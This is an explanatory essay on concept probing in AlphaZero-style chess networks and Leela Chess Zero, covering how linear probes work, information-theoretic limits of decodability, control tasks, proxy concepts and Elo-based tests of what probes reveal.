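# Concept probing in AlphaZero and other game-playing networks, and what decodability shows

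## AlphaZero-type networks, chess concepts and probes

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. Its neural network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. In between, it computes more than 300,000 unlabeled numbers, called activations. Concept probing tests what information these activations hold. A researcher picks a chess concept, such as king safety or a threatened checkmate, and trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict it from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on positions that were not in its training data, the activations contain information about the concept.

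A successful probe can't establish on its own that the network understands king safety or sees a mate coming, because information can be present in the activations without affecting the move. How much we can infer from the probe about the network's evaluation of a position, and about its foresight, depends on how the network works and on exactly what the probe measures.

### Self-play, the two heads and the search

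Older chess engines evaluated positions with features that people wrote by hand. Stockfish, the open-source engine that won the 2016 computer championship, added up weighted scores for material, pawn structure, mobility, king safety and so on, then searched tens of millions of positions per second. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, replaced the handwritten features with a single network:

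(p, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, p is a list of probabilities over moves, and v estimates the expected result, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The part of the network that outputs p is called the policy head, and the part that outputs v is called the value head.

The full program chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which uses both heads to explore continuations, rather than by simply playing the move with the highest p. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a path down a tree of possible moves. At each step the search favours moves to which the policy head gives high probability, that have led to good values so far, and that it has rarely tried. The value head scores the position at the end of the path, and that score enters the running average of every move along it. After many simulations, the proportion of visits to each move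 available in the current position gives a second distribution over moves, π. In competitive play the program picks the most visited move.

Training closes the loop. The network starts with random weights, so the first games are nonsense. Both sides choose their moves from π, after 800 simulations per move, until the game ends with some result z. Gradient descent, a procedure that changes the weights in small steps, then reduces this loss:

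(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the value head to predict the result of the game. The second trains the policy head to match the distribution that the search produced, and the third keeps the weights θ small. As the network improves, it guides the search better, and the search supplies better targets. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps on 44 million games of chess in about nine hours, and the trained program then lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

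The second term gives a reason to expect some look-ahead, meaning computation within one pass of the network that represents future moves and lets them affect the present choice. The policy head works from the current position, but its target comes from a search that has already tried hundreds of continuations, so training rewards any computation inside the network that anticipates what the search would find. This isn't evidence that look-ahead occurs, because a large enough set of pattern rules would lower the same loss.

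Probing studies usually examine the network without the search. In the match against Stockfish, AlphaZero evaluated about 80,000 positions per second and had a minute per move, which comes to nearly five million evaluations for one decision. A probe examines only one of them. The main decoding study of the network is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021; peer-reviewed version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2022). It describes its target as the "intuitive" side of chess play, as opposed to the calculation that MCTS performs. A finding about the network therefore doesn't establish what the whole engine can do, since the search may find a mate that isn't represented in the network's activations.

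The network still plays well without search, so search can't account for all of its skill. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, put a comparable network's rating without search above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, entered the same model there with some randomness in its opening moves and measured a rating of roughly 2100 to 2300, depending on the time limit.

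### Inside AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero's chess network takes 119 planes as input, each an 8×8 grid with one cell per square of the board. Twelve planes mark where each side's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens and king stand, and two more record repetitions. The network receives these fourteen planes for the current position and for each of the seven before it, which makes 112. The last seven planes hold the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. The program turns the board to face the player whose turn it is.

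The body of the network has 20 residual blocks. Each block computes a correction from the previous block's activations, adds it to them and sets negative results to zero. Because of the addition, a block can easily pass information along unchanged. Each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 8×8×256 = 16,384 activations, which the probes read. The corrections come from convolutions, small filters that combine each square only with its immediate neighbours. Information therefore spreads gradually, and it takes several blocks to connect a bishop in one corner with its target in the opposite corner.

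Both heads take the output of the twentieth block as input. The value head reduces it to one number between −1 and 1. The policy head produces 73 numbers for each square, one for each way a piece on that square might move: 56 along ranks, files and diagonals, 8 knight jumps and 9 promotions to a piece other than a queen. That makes 4,672 candidate moves, and the program discards the illegal ones. Because the heads share a body, decoding information from the body with a probe doesn't show which head, if either, uses it.

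Researchers outside DeepMind mostly work with Leela Chess Zero (Leela), which *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes as an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. Volunteers' computers generate the self-play games, and a central server trains the network on them. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) reports that the project releases its finished networks and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, and that one family of its networks has AlphaZero's architecture.

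The later Leela networks are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A transformer processes units called tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets every token draw information from every other in a single layer. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board rather than the fragments of text a language model uses, so a1 can draw information directly from h8. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers, 109 million parameters and 768 activations per square in each layer. It learned from search results produced by an earlier Leela network rather than from its own games, but its training objective was close to AlphaZero's. Jenner and colleagues adapted it to read the current position without the preceding ones, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses the same adapted version. In matches between full Leela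 engines, Monroe and colleagues found that a transformer added over 100 Elo points (the standard measure of chess strength) compared with a convolutional network of about the same size.

Square tokens are useful for probing because a researcher can examine the activations belonging to one square, such as the one where a piece would land two moves from now. AlphaZero's blocks also keep the shape of the board, but McGrath and colleagues caution that nothing forces the activations at e4 to be about e4. The same caution applies to Leela. Jenner and colleagues found that activations in the trained network did correspond to their squares in meaningful ways, but the network's design does not guarantee this.

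### Concepts and linear probes

In this literature a concept is a function that assigns a number to a position. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the definition with the bishop pair:

c(s) = 1 if the player to move has a bishop on light squares and a bishop on dark squares, and 0 otherwise

Other concepts have integer values, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous ones, such as Stockfish's mobility score. A program calculates all of them, so a researcher can label a hundred thousand positions without human annotators. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 more themselves.

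Stockfish's king safety is a formula that combines the pieces attacking squares near the king, the king's pawn shelter and various penalties. This is a much narrower notion than a chess player's, and a probe for king safety is trained to predict the formula's output. A grandmaster's assessment of a given position might differ from the formula's, and so might the network's. The probe's error would then reflect that difference rather than missing information.

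A linear probe predicts the concept as a weighted sum of the activations in one layer:

ĉ = w·z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations, w holds one weight for each, and b is a constant. For a yes/no concept, the probe passes this sum through a curve that converts it to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as a probability. Fitting the probe changes only w and b, not the weights of the chess network. The probe is limited to a weighted sum because a more powerful one could work out the concept from the piece positions by itself, and we would then learn little about the network from its success. McGrath and colleagues also penalised the size of the probe's weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so that each probe relies on a small fraction of the activations. They fitted a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint.

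A probe has so many weights that it can fit chance patterns in its training positions, so researchers split their data. McGrath and colleagues drew positions from 100,000 recorded human games and removed duplicates. For continuous concepts, they trained on 100,000 positions, used another 30,000 to set the strength of the penalty, and kept a final 30,000 only for testing. They used the same positions at every checkpoint, so any change in a probe's score had to come from the network.

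For continuous concepts the score is r-squared:

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

Both sums run over the test positions, and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. At r² = 0.75, the squared error is a quarter of that from always predicting the average, so a typical error is about half the concept's standard deviation.

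For yes/no concepts McGrath and colleagues first balanced the data, with equal numbers of positive and negative positions. Guessing then gets half of them right, and they rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0:

s = 2 × (share correct) − 1

A probe that is right on 80% of positions scores 0.6. Without the balancing, the formula would be very misleading. If only one position in twenty contained a mate threat, a probe that always predicted "no" would be right 95% of the time and score 0.9.

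McGrath and colleagues say that the rescaling allows direct comparison between the two kinds of concept, but that seems too strong. A probe that is right on 80% of a balanced set of positions has a rescaled accuracy of 0.6, but if its yes/no answers are treated as the numbers 1 and 0, its r² is only 0.2. Calculated this way, r² equals 2s − 1, where s is the rescaled accuracy, so the rescaled accuracy is higher than r² for every probe that isn't perfect.

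### Four claims about one mate threat

Suppose it is White's turn, with White's king on g1 behind unmoved pawns on f2, g2 and h2. A black rook is on the open d-file, and no white piece can capture on d1 or block on e1 or f1. If White passed, Black could checkmate by moving the rook to d1. One of McGrath and colleagues' own concepts, `has_mate_threat`, is true in positions like this, where the opponent could mate in one move if the turn passed to them. White can defend by moving the h-pawn to h3, which gives the king an escape square. At least four different claims about the network and this threat are easy to confuse.

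The weakest claim is that the threat is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from the activations, on unseen positions, better than suitable controls do. A probe score is direct evidence for this claim. But the probe may be detecting a proxy, another property that tends to accompany the concept. For example, a black rook on an open file opposite three unmoved pawns often goes with a back-rank mate, so a probe that learned only this pattern would be right much of the time. Testing on new positions doesn't expose the mistake, because the pattern and the threat occur together there too.

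One can also claim that the network computes the threat rather than carrying it over from the input. The position determines whether there is a threat, and no layer can contain more information about the position than the input does, but a layer can put that information into a form that a weighted sum can read. The number of white pawns is already in that form in the input, because it is the sum of the pawn plane, so recovering it from block 10 with a probe shows only that the network didn't lose it. Detecting the mate threat requires combining the rook's path, the king's escape squares and the possible defences, and a weighted sum of piece locations is poorly suited to that. If a probe for the threat does much better on a later layer than on the raw input, the network has probably computed part of the answer in between.

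A claim about use is even stronger. The network uses the threat information if changing it inside the network changes the output in the way the concept implies. In the example, removing it from the activations should make the policy head put less probability on h3 and more on moves that ignore the danger. Even a high probe score can't show this, because fitting a probe doesn't change the chess network. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation. A low score doesn't refute use either, because the network may use threat information stored in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

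The evidence for the last claim, look-ahead, is the easiest to overread. McGrath and colleagues found that probes could predict `has_mate_threat` well, increasingly so in later layers, and concluded that the network had learned "at least a single-move lookahead". But the concept is a function of the current position, even though its definition mentions a future move. A network could recognise the back-rank pattern by its geometry, as an experienced player does at a glance, without representing the rook's move to d1 as a future move. Jenner and colleagues likewise distinguish look-ahead from heuristics that respond to how the current board looks. The definition also assumes that White passes, so it leaves out White's reply, and looking ahead in chess is mainly a matter of working out what happens after a reply. To support the claim in this position, a researcher would have to find the move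 to d1 represented in the activations as a future move, and then show that disturbing this representation changes the probability the network assigns to playing h3 now.

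## What a probe's accuracy measures

No layer of the network can contain more information about a concept than the input does, but a limited model, such as a linear probe, can extract that information more easily from some layers than from others. A probe's accuracy measures how accessible the information in a layer is to that particular probe.

### Why no layer adds information

The standard measure of how much the activations Z tell us about a concept C is mutual information:

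I(C; Z) = H(C) − H(C | Z)

H(C), the entropy, is our uncertainty about the concept before we look at the activations, and H(C | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For a yes/no concept on balanced data, H(C) is one bit. The data processing inequality applies whenever Z₂ is computed from Z₁ alone:

I(C; Z₁) ≥ I(C; Z₂)

Each block of AlphaZero receives only the previous block's output, so information about a mate threat can be lost from one block to the next but not added. McGrath and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that maps every input to zero, which loses all the information. At the other extreme, every position produces different activations, and every layer keeps all the information about whether there is a mate threat. This would be equally true of an untrained network with random weights.

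Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved the corresponding result for BERT, a language model. If no two sentences produce identical activations, a mild assumption for long lists of real numbers, then BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. Taken literally, this makes it pointless to look for grammar in the activations, and they suggest that probing "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all".

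Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and we can drop that assumption. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the example of an intercepted encrypted message. Its mutual information with the sender's plans is high, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but an ordinary reader learns nothing from it. Their definition therefore names a family V of predictors that the reader may use:

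H_V(C | Z) = the lowest average of −log f(C | Z) that any predictor f in V can reach

I_V(Z → C) = H_V(C) − H_V(C | Z)

H_V(C) is the same minimum for predictors that don't see Z. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, computation can increase I_V, as decryption does for someone who can only read plain text. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) states more carefully that the computation makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

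When V consists of linear predictors with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, Xu and colleagues show that usable information equals the best r² multiplied by the variance of the concept. The r² in the chess studies therefore measures the information a linear predictor can use, up to a scale factor. McGrath and colleagues interpret their probes in much the same way. A measured r² is only a lower estimate, because a probe fitted with a penalty on a limited number of positions may fall short of the best possible weighted sum.

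The reason to use a linear probe is that the next block also starts by taking weighted sums of the activations, so the rest of the network could easily use information that the probe can read. The similarity is only rough, because a probe can add up activations from all 64 squares at once, while the next convolution combines only neighbouring squares. A block also contains nonlinear steps that a linear probe lacks.

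### Strong and weak probes

Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest probe available. Any probe q gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

I(C; Z) ≥ H(C) − H_q(C | Z)

H_q(C | Z) is the probe's average prediction loss (cross-entropy), and a better probe tightens the bound. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the activations encode the concept or the probe has merely learned it, because the two are equivalent.

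They applied this to grammar in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. Their baseline was fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. For parts of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, its estimate was higher in all eleven, but by 12% at most. Some of the estimated gains were negative, which is impossible for the true gain, so even the best probes were well short of perfect.

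But Pimentel and colleagues recognise that the argument undermines itself, because we would learn about the language from a perfect probe and nothing about BERT. Likewise, a perfect probe for king safety would recover Stockfish's formula just as accurately from an untrained network as from AlphaZero, provided that neither had lost any information. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted, but they leave it to others to define ease of extraction.

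Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, had taken the opposite approach and tried to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that every occurrence of "pizza", for example, had the same meaningless label. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

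A linear probe got 97.2% of real tags right and 71.2% of random ones, for a selectivity (the difference between the two) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe was marginally more accurate on real tags, but it could memorise nearly any labelling of the vocabulary. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy on real tags only to 97.2% and raised its selectivity to 16.6. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, nonlinear probes were more accurate than the simplest probe even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned them for selectivity. Some of the information therefore probably wasn't available in a simple form.

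Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which they consider a legitimate part of knowing a language. Control accuracy also depends on the activations as well as the probe, because a probe can memorise a word's tag only if the activations reveal which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a probe that works by prompting the language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

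Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort directly. Suppose Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. In their online code, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that portion, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion, using −log₂ p bits for a label to which the probe gave probability p. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If a simple rule relates the activations to the labels, the probe learns it early and the total message is short. A second method, the variational code, explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights.

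On ELMo's first layer, a large probe reached 97.5% accuracy on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. The online code needed 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones, and the variational code needed 85 and 470. The two tasks differed by about six points in accuracy but by a factor of more than five in description length, which did not require a search for a suitably weak probe. Description length would be a useful complement to r² for chess, since it would distinguish concepts that a probe can learn from a few hundred positions from those that require a hundred thousand. McGrath and colleagues mention the method as a possible improvement on theirs.

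### What the controls rule out

The simplest control is to train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If a probe on block 10 scores much better, this suggests that the network has computed part of the concept by that point, but it may not have learned to do so through training. Each of AlphaZero's blocks outputs more than twice as many numbers as the input contains, so even random weights give a probe many new combinations of the input to use, as McGrath and colleagues note.

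Probing an untrained network of the same design gives a baseline. If the trained network scores higher, the architecture and random mixing can't explain the whole score. A tie is harder to interpret, because the two probes may reach similar accuracy in different ways. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, a linear probe for parts of speech scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained one. They explain the gap by suggesting that the probe on the untrained network relied much more on recognising individual words.

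A control with random labels rules out less in chess than in language. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and apply it in testing. Chess positions rarely recur, and McGrath and colleagues removed the duplicates, so any probe trained to predict a random number for each position should fail on unseen ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports this pattern on artificial sequence tasks with shuffled labels. Control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing gives 0.5, while the real probes scored above 0.999. Beating such a control rules out little beyond errors like overlap between training and test data.

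A more demanding chess control would assign the random labels according to something that recurs, such as the square of the opponent's king. The probe could then succeed by reading the king's location and memorising the label for each of the 64 squares, and its score would show how accurate a probe can be using this method.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) adapted selectivity to Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite edges. They moved the contents of each cell to another cell by a consistent rule, kept the original labels, and trained a second set of probes on the network's activations for these shuffled boards. Shuffling preserves the information in the input but destroys the patterns that matter in Hex. If the rule is the same for every board, a linear probe on the raw input should do equally well on real and shuffled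 boards, because it can rearrange its weights. A higher score on real boards in a later layer then means that the layer responds to the geometry of the game.

Shuffling doesn't show that the network learned this response. A convolution with random weights also combines neighbouring cells, and shuffling separates those cells, so an untrained network might respond the same way. The shuffled boards are also unlike anything in training, which could degrade the activations for reasons unrelated to the concept.

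### Unused information and absent concepts

A probe could pass all of these controls and still mislead us about what the network represents and uses, as a small example shows.

Suppose a layer holds just two numbers, a and b, which are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1. The rest of the network uses only a to compute the probability of some move.

A probe for b reaches r² = 1 by putting a weight of 1 on b and 0 on a. Setting b to zero in every position changes no move probability, so the network doesn't use b even though the probe decodes it perfectly.

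Now take a third property of the position:

c = 0.9a + 0.44e

Here e is another feature of the position, independent of a and b and with variance 1, which this layer has lost. The factor 0.44 is the square root of 0.19 and gives c a variance of 1 as well. The correlation between a and c is 0.9. A probe for c can do no better than predict 0.9a, which leaves an error variance of 0.19 and therefore r² = 0.81. A researcher who ablates (removes) the direction that the probe found will set a to zero, and the move probabilities will change. The decoding and ablation results now both suggest that the network represents c and uses it, but the layer doesn't represent c, and the probe predicted it from a.

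To expose the proxy, we need to test the probe on positions where a and c are uncorrelated. The fitted probe still predicts 0.9a, so its error variance rises to 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and r² drops from 0.81 to −0.81, which is worse than always predicting the average. A new probe fitted to these positions would score 0. If the layer had contained c as a third number, the original probe would have read it directly and scored 1 on both sets.

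In the back-rank example, the suspected proxy was a black rook on an open file opposite three unmoved pawns. We could collect equal numbers of positions with both the pattern and a mate threat, only the pattern, only the threat, and neither. A probe that relies only on the pattern would be right on exactly half of them.

An easier check is to give the probe the proxy directly and measure how much adding the activations improves its accuracy. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls the formal version of this measure usable conditional information. In the example, *a* alone gives r² = 0.81 for *c*, and adding the activations does not increase it.

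*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses control labels for this kind of check. It used probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's activations from one point in its step-by-step reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might just have been detecting how far along the reasoning a state was. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same point. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A chess version could shuffle mate-threat labels only among positions that share the open-file pattern.

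Ordinary selectivity would have missed the problem with c, because the probe scores 0.81 on the real values and about 0 on random ones. Random labels break the link to both the concept and the proxy, so high selectivity can't show which of them the probe is reading. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inside of neural networks, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

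This works only for proxies that someone has thought of, and some proxies can't be separated from the concept. McGrath and colleagues describe a queen that can't move without exposing its king to check. Moving that queen away to save it from capture would put the king in check, so two concepts change together. Because the rules of chess tie many concepts together in this way, perfectly matched test positions may not exist.

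The unused number b is also a realistic case, because each of AlphaZero's blocks adds a correction to the activations it receives. This skip connection carries an activation forward unchanged wherever the correction is zero. A number that appears in block 2 will therefore reach block 20 unless a later block learns to cancel it, and training favors cancelling it only if it increases the loss. McGrath and colleagues found that the same activation in consecutive layers typically responds to similar input patterns, as we'd expect from copying. So high accuracy for a concept in block 20 may mean only that no block erased it. A rise in accuracy from one block to the next is better evidence of computation.

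Studies outside chess report similar problems. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) cites Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who showed that probes may still predict properties of a concept that the researchers had removed from a network's training data. It also cites Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), who found that deleting what a probe detects can destroy other features that the network needs, since the probe probably relies on them too. This happens to *a* in the example. The paper lists Belinkov's review of probing classifiers (2022) among the works that question the method's reliability.

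### Concepts that a probe misses

A probe can also understate what a network encodes, and sparse probes are especially prone to this. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of 64 activations, one per square, that are positive on the square of the opponent's queen if it can be captured and zero everywhere else. Adding up the 64 numbers shows whether the queen can be captured. But a sparse probe is trained with a penalty on every nonzero weight, and a weight on a square where queens are rarely captured may not reduce the error enough to offset its penalty.

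A rough calculation shows that the effect can be large. Suppose the queen can be captured in half of the positions, equally often on each square, and the activation for its square is then 1. The concept is coded as 0 or 1. McGrath and colleagues tried penalties of 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for continuous concepts. With their formula for fitting those probes, the best r² would be about 0.85 at the weakest penalty and 0.42 at the middle one. At the strongest, all 64 weights would be zero and the probe would detect nothing. Larger activations need smaller weights, so with an activation of 10 the best r² would be nearly 0.99 even at the strongest penalty. The score therefore depends partly on the scale and spatial spread of the activations, which have little to do with whether the information is present.

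Linear probes can also miss information that is present in a nonlinear form. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* makes the general point that such a code can have high total information but low usable information. Opposite-coloured bishops are a simple example in chess. Suppose each side has one bishop, and the layer holds two numbers: u is +1 if White's bishop is on light squares and −1 if it's on dark ones, and v is the same for Black's. The bishops have opposite colours exactly when the product uv is −1. But if all four combinations are equally common, neither number helps on its own, and the best-fitting weighted sum gives both a weight of zero, so r² = 0.

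Pálsson and Björnsson showed this kind of failure in a network that they knew contained the information. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to compress chess positions from 768 numbers to 32. Its reconstructions were 99.7% accurate. At each stage of training, they probed the compressed layer and the reconstruction for whether White had a queen and whether that queen was on its starting square. The reconstruction depends only on the 32 compressed numbers, so by the data processing inequality those numbers must hold at least as much information as the reconstruction.

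The linear probe nevertheless became less accurate on the compressed layer as training went on, while its accuracy on the reconstruction kept rising or stayed at 100%. A researcher who probed only the compressed layer would have concluded that the network was losing information about the queen. A probe with two hidden layers followed the true trend much more closely. The compressed layer is an extreme case because it has only 32 numbers, far fewer than AlphaZero's blocks, but a linear probe's falling accuracy isn't enough to show that a network has discarded a concept.

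The obvious precaution is to repeat the analysis with a stronger probe. *Refit the Probe* did this for networks on which a linear probe had scored poorly, and a probe with one hidden layer did no better (in one layer of the network, it scored 0.525 against the linear probe's 0.560). If a stronger probe does succeed, though, it is again unclear how much of the result the probe computed itself.

### Testing probes against playing strength

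In a game, we can measure directly how much a concept matters by training a program without it and counting how many games it loses. Pálsson and Björnsson did this with Stockfish 15.1. Recent versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network that, unlike AlphaZero's, has no policy head. For each of six concepts, they trained a separate copy of the network, leaving out every training position in which that concept was present. Each restricted program then played 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions.

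| Concept missing from training | Elo points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has a bishop pair | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has a rook pair | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has a knight pair | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

They included the last concept because they expected it to be irrelevant, and its effect is indistinguishable from zero. To check that the training had removed what they intended, they also estimated how much each network valued the pieces. The network trained without bishop-pair advantages undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without queen advantages valued a queen about half a pawn lower.

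They then used a million positions from human games to train three kinds of probe on the network's second layer: a linear probe, a set of decision trees and a small neural network. The table shows how well three uses of the probe scores correlated with the Elo losses.

| Probe | Accuracy on the regular network | Drop in accuracy when training omits the concept | Margin over an untrained network |
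| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that a probe's accuracy alone doesn't reliably show how important a concept is. They recommend a neural-network probe, combined with retraining where possible, and found the untrained baseline unhelpful. I would put less weight on the ranking than they do.

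With only six concepts, the usual 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.73, and from about 0.4 to 0.99 for a correlation of 0.92. The data are consistent with their recommendation but can't establish that one probe or measure is better than another.

The comparison between the bishop pair and the knight pair doesn't depend on those correlations. Probes detected a bishop-pair advantage and a knight-pair advantage with nearly identical accuracy, but leaving out the bishop-pair advantage lowered Elo by about twice as much. Ranking the concepts by probe accuracy would have missed this difference.

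In the restricted networks, probe accuracy for the queen and the bishop pair fell noticeably when training had omitted the concept, so part of the original score did reflect something the network had learned. For the less important concepts, accuracy stayed about the same. For example, a probe could read a knight-pair advantage about as well as before from the activations of a network that had never trained on a position with one. This is probably because the knights' locations are in the input and survive the first two layers, like b in the example.

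The Elo loss is an imperfect standard because it measures how much weaker a program becomes when it never trains on certain positions, not whether the regular network uses the information that a probe finds in it. Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge that leaving out those positions may also keep the program from learning other useful things. The method would be harder to apply to AlphaZero, which generates its own training games. A researcher could filter the positions that the network trains on, but the search would still explore positions of the excluded kind, and its results would affect the training targets.

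## Human concepts decoded from AlphaZero and other game networks

Pálsson and Björnsson probed one layer of a fully trained network for six concepts. McGrath and colleagues had already probed every layer of AlphaZero's network for 209 concepts, at checkpoints throughout training. Their results show when in training and at which layers each concept becomes decodable. AlphaZero is a good subject because it can't have copied the concepts from human games, whereas a language model could have learned human grammar from its training text.

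### A probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint

McGrath and colleagues took their 93 Stockfish 8 concepts from 13 terms in its evaluation function, such as material, mobility, threats and king safety. Stockfish calculates nine of these terms for each side and as a difference between the sides, and the other four only as a difference. Each score has a middlegame value, an endgame value and a blend of the two, which gives 9 × 3 × 3 + 4 × 3 = 93. Many of the concepts are therefore closely related, and a probe that succeeds on one will probably succeed on several. The 116 concepts that McGrath and colleagues wrote themselves describe more specific features, such as whether the player to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen.

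To fit a probe for a continuous concept, they looked for the weights w and constant b that minimise

average of (c − ĉ)² + λ Σ|wᵢ|

The average runs over the training positions, ĉ is the probe's prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, known as an L1 penalty. To see why it removes weights entirely, take a probe with a single activation. Scale the activation and the concept so that both have mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them, which we can assume is positive. The expression becomes

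1 − 2ρw + w² + λw

for positive w. Its minimum is at w = ρ − λ/2 if ρ is larger than λ/2, and otherwise the best weight is exactly zero. At λ = 0.01, the probe would ignore an activation whose correlation with the concept is below 0.005. That sounds lenient, but the full probe has 16,384 activations to choose from, and it also drops those that add little to what the others already provide.

Balancing the data left fewer positions for training probes on rare yes/no concepts, though the smallest training set still had 50,363. Each of the 209 concepts needs a probe for the raw input and one for each of the 20 blocks, which makes 209 × 21 = 4,389 probes per checkpoint.

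### How to read a what-when-where plot

McGrath and colleagues combined the scores for each concept into what they call a what-when-where plot. "What" is the concept, "when" is the training step, and "where" is the layer. We can think of the plot as a grid with a probe's test score in every cell. Here is part of such a grid, with invented numbers:

| | Step 0 | Step 16,000 | Step 64,000 | Step 1,000,000 |
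| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Block 5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Block 10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Block 20 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

Each column shows how decodability changes with depth at one checkpoint, and each row shows how it changes over training at one depth. The input row is constant because every checkpoint uses the same positions and labels.

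The column for step 0 is the untrained-network control, because the weights are still random. It has the same number of activations at each depth as the trained network. In the invented grid, a probe scores 0.20 from the input alone and 0.25 after ten random blocks. The rise from 0.25 to 0.85 at block 10 happened during training.

### What became decodable during training

Many of the real plots show a similar pattern. Scores are low on the input, and they are low throughout the network from initialization until around 32,000 training steps, about 3% of this run's million steps. Later in training, scores rise steeply across the first blocks and level off, typically beyond block 10.

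McGrath and colleagues conclude from the levelling off that the network has by then finished the computations relevant to these concepts, and that the later blocks choose moves or compute features outside the concept set. The skip connections would produce the same levelling off by carrying activations forward, whether or not a later block uses them. The choice of concepts probably matters too, because Stockfish had to evaluate positions very quickly. Its programmers therefore favoured terms that are quick to calculate, and a few blocks may be enough to compute something similar. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, and most of the patterns from the later layers remain unexplained.

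A concept can become easier to decode without the network having computed something difficult. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), the bishop pair appears most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers. But a weighted sum of the raw input can count a player's bishops, and two bishops almost always stand on opposite colours, so in principle a linear probe could detect the pair from the input nearly perfectly. A sparse probe has trouble because it needs a separate weight for every square where a bishop might stand. Part of the rise may therefore come from the network gathering the bishops' locations into fewer activations, which a sparse probe can read more easily.

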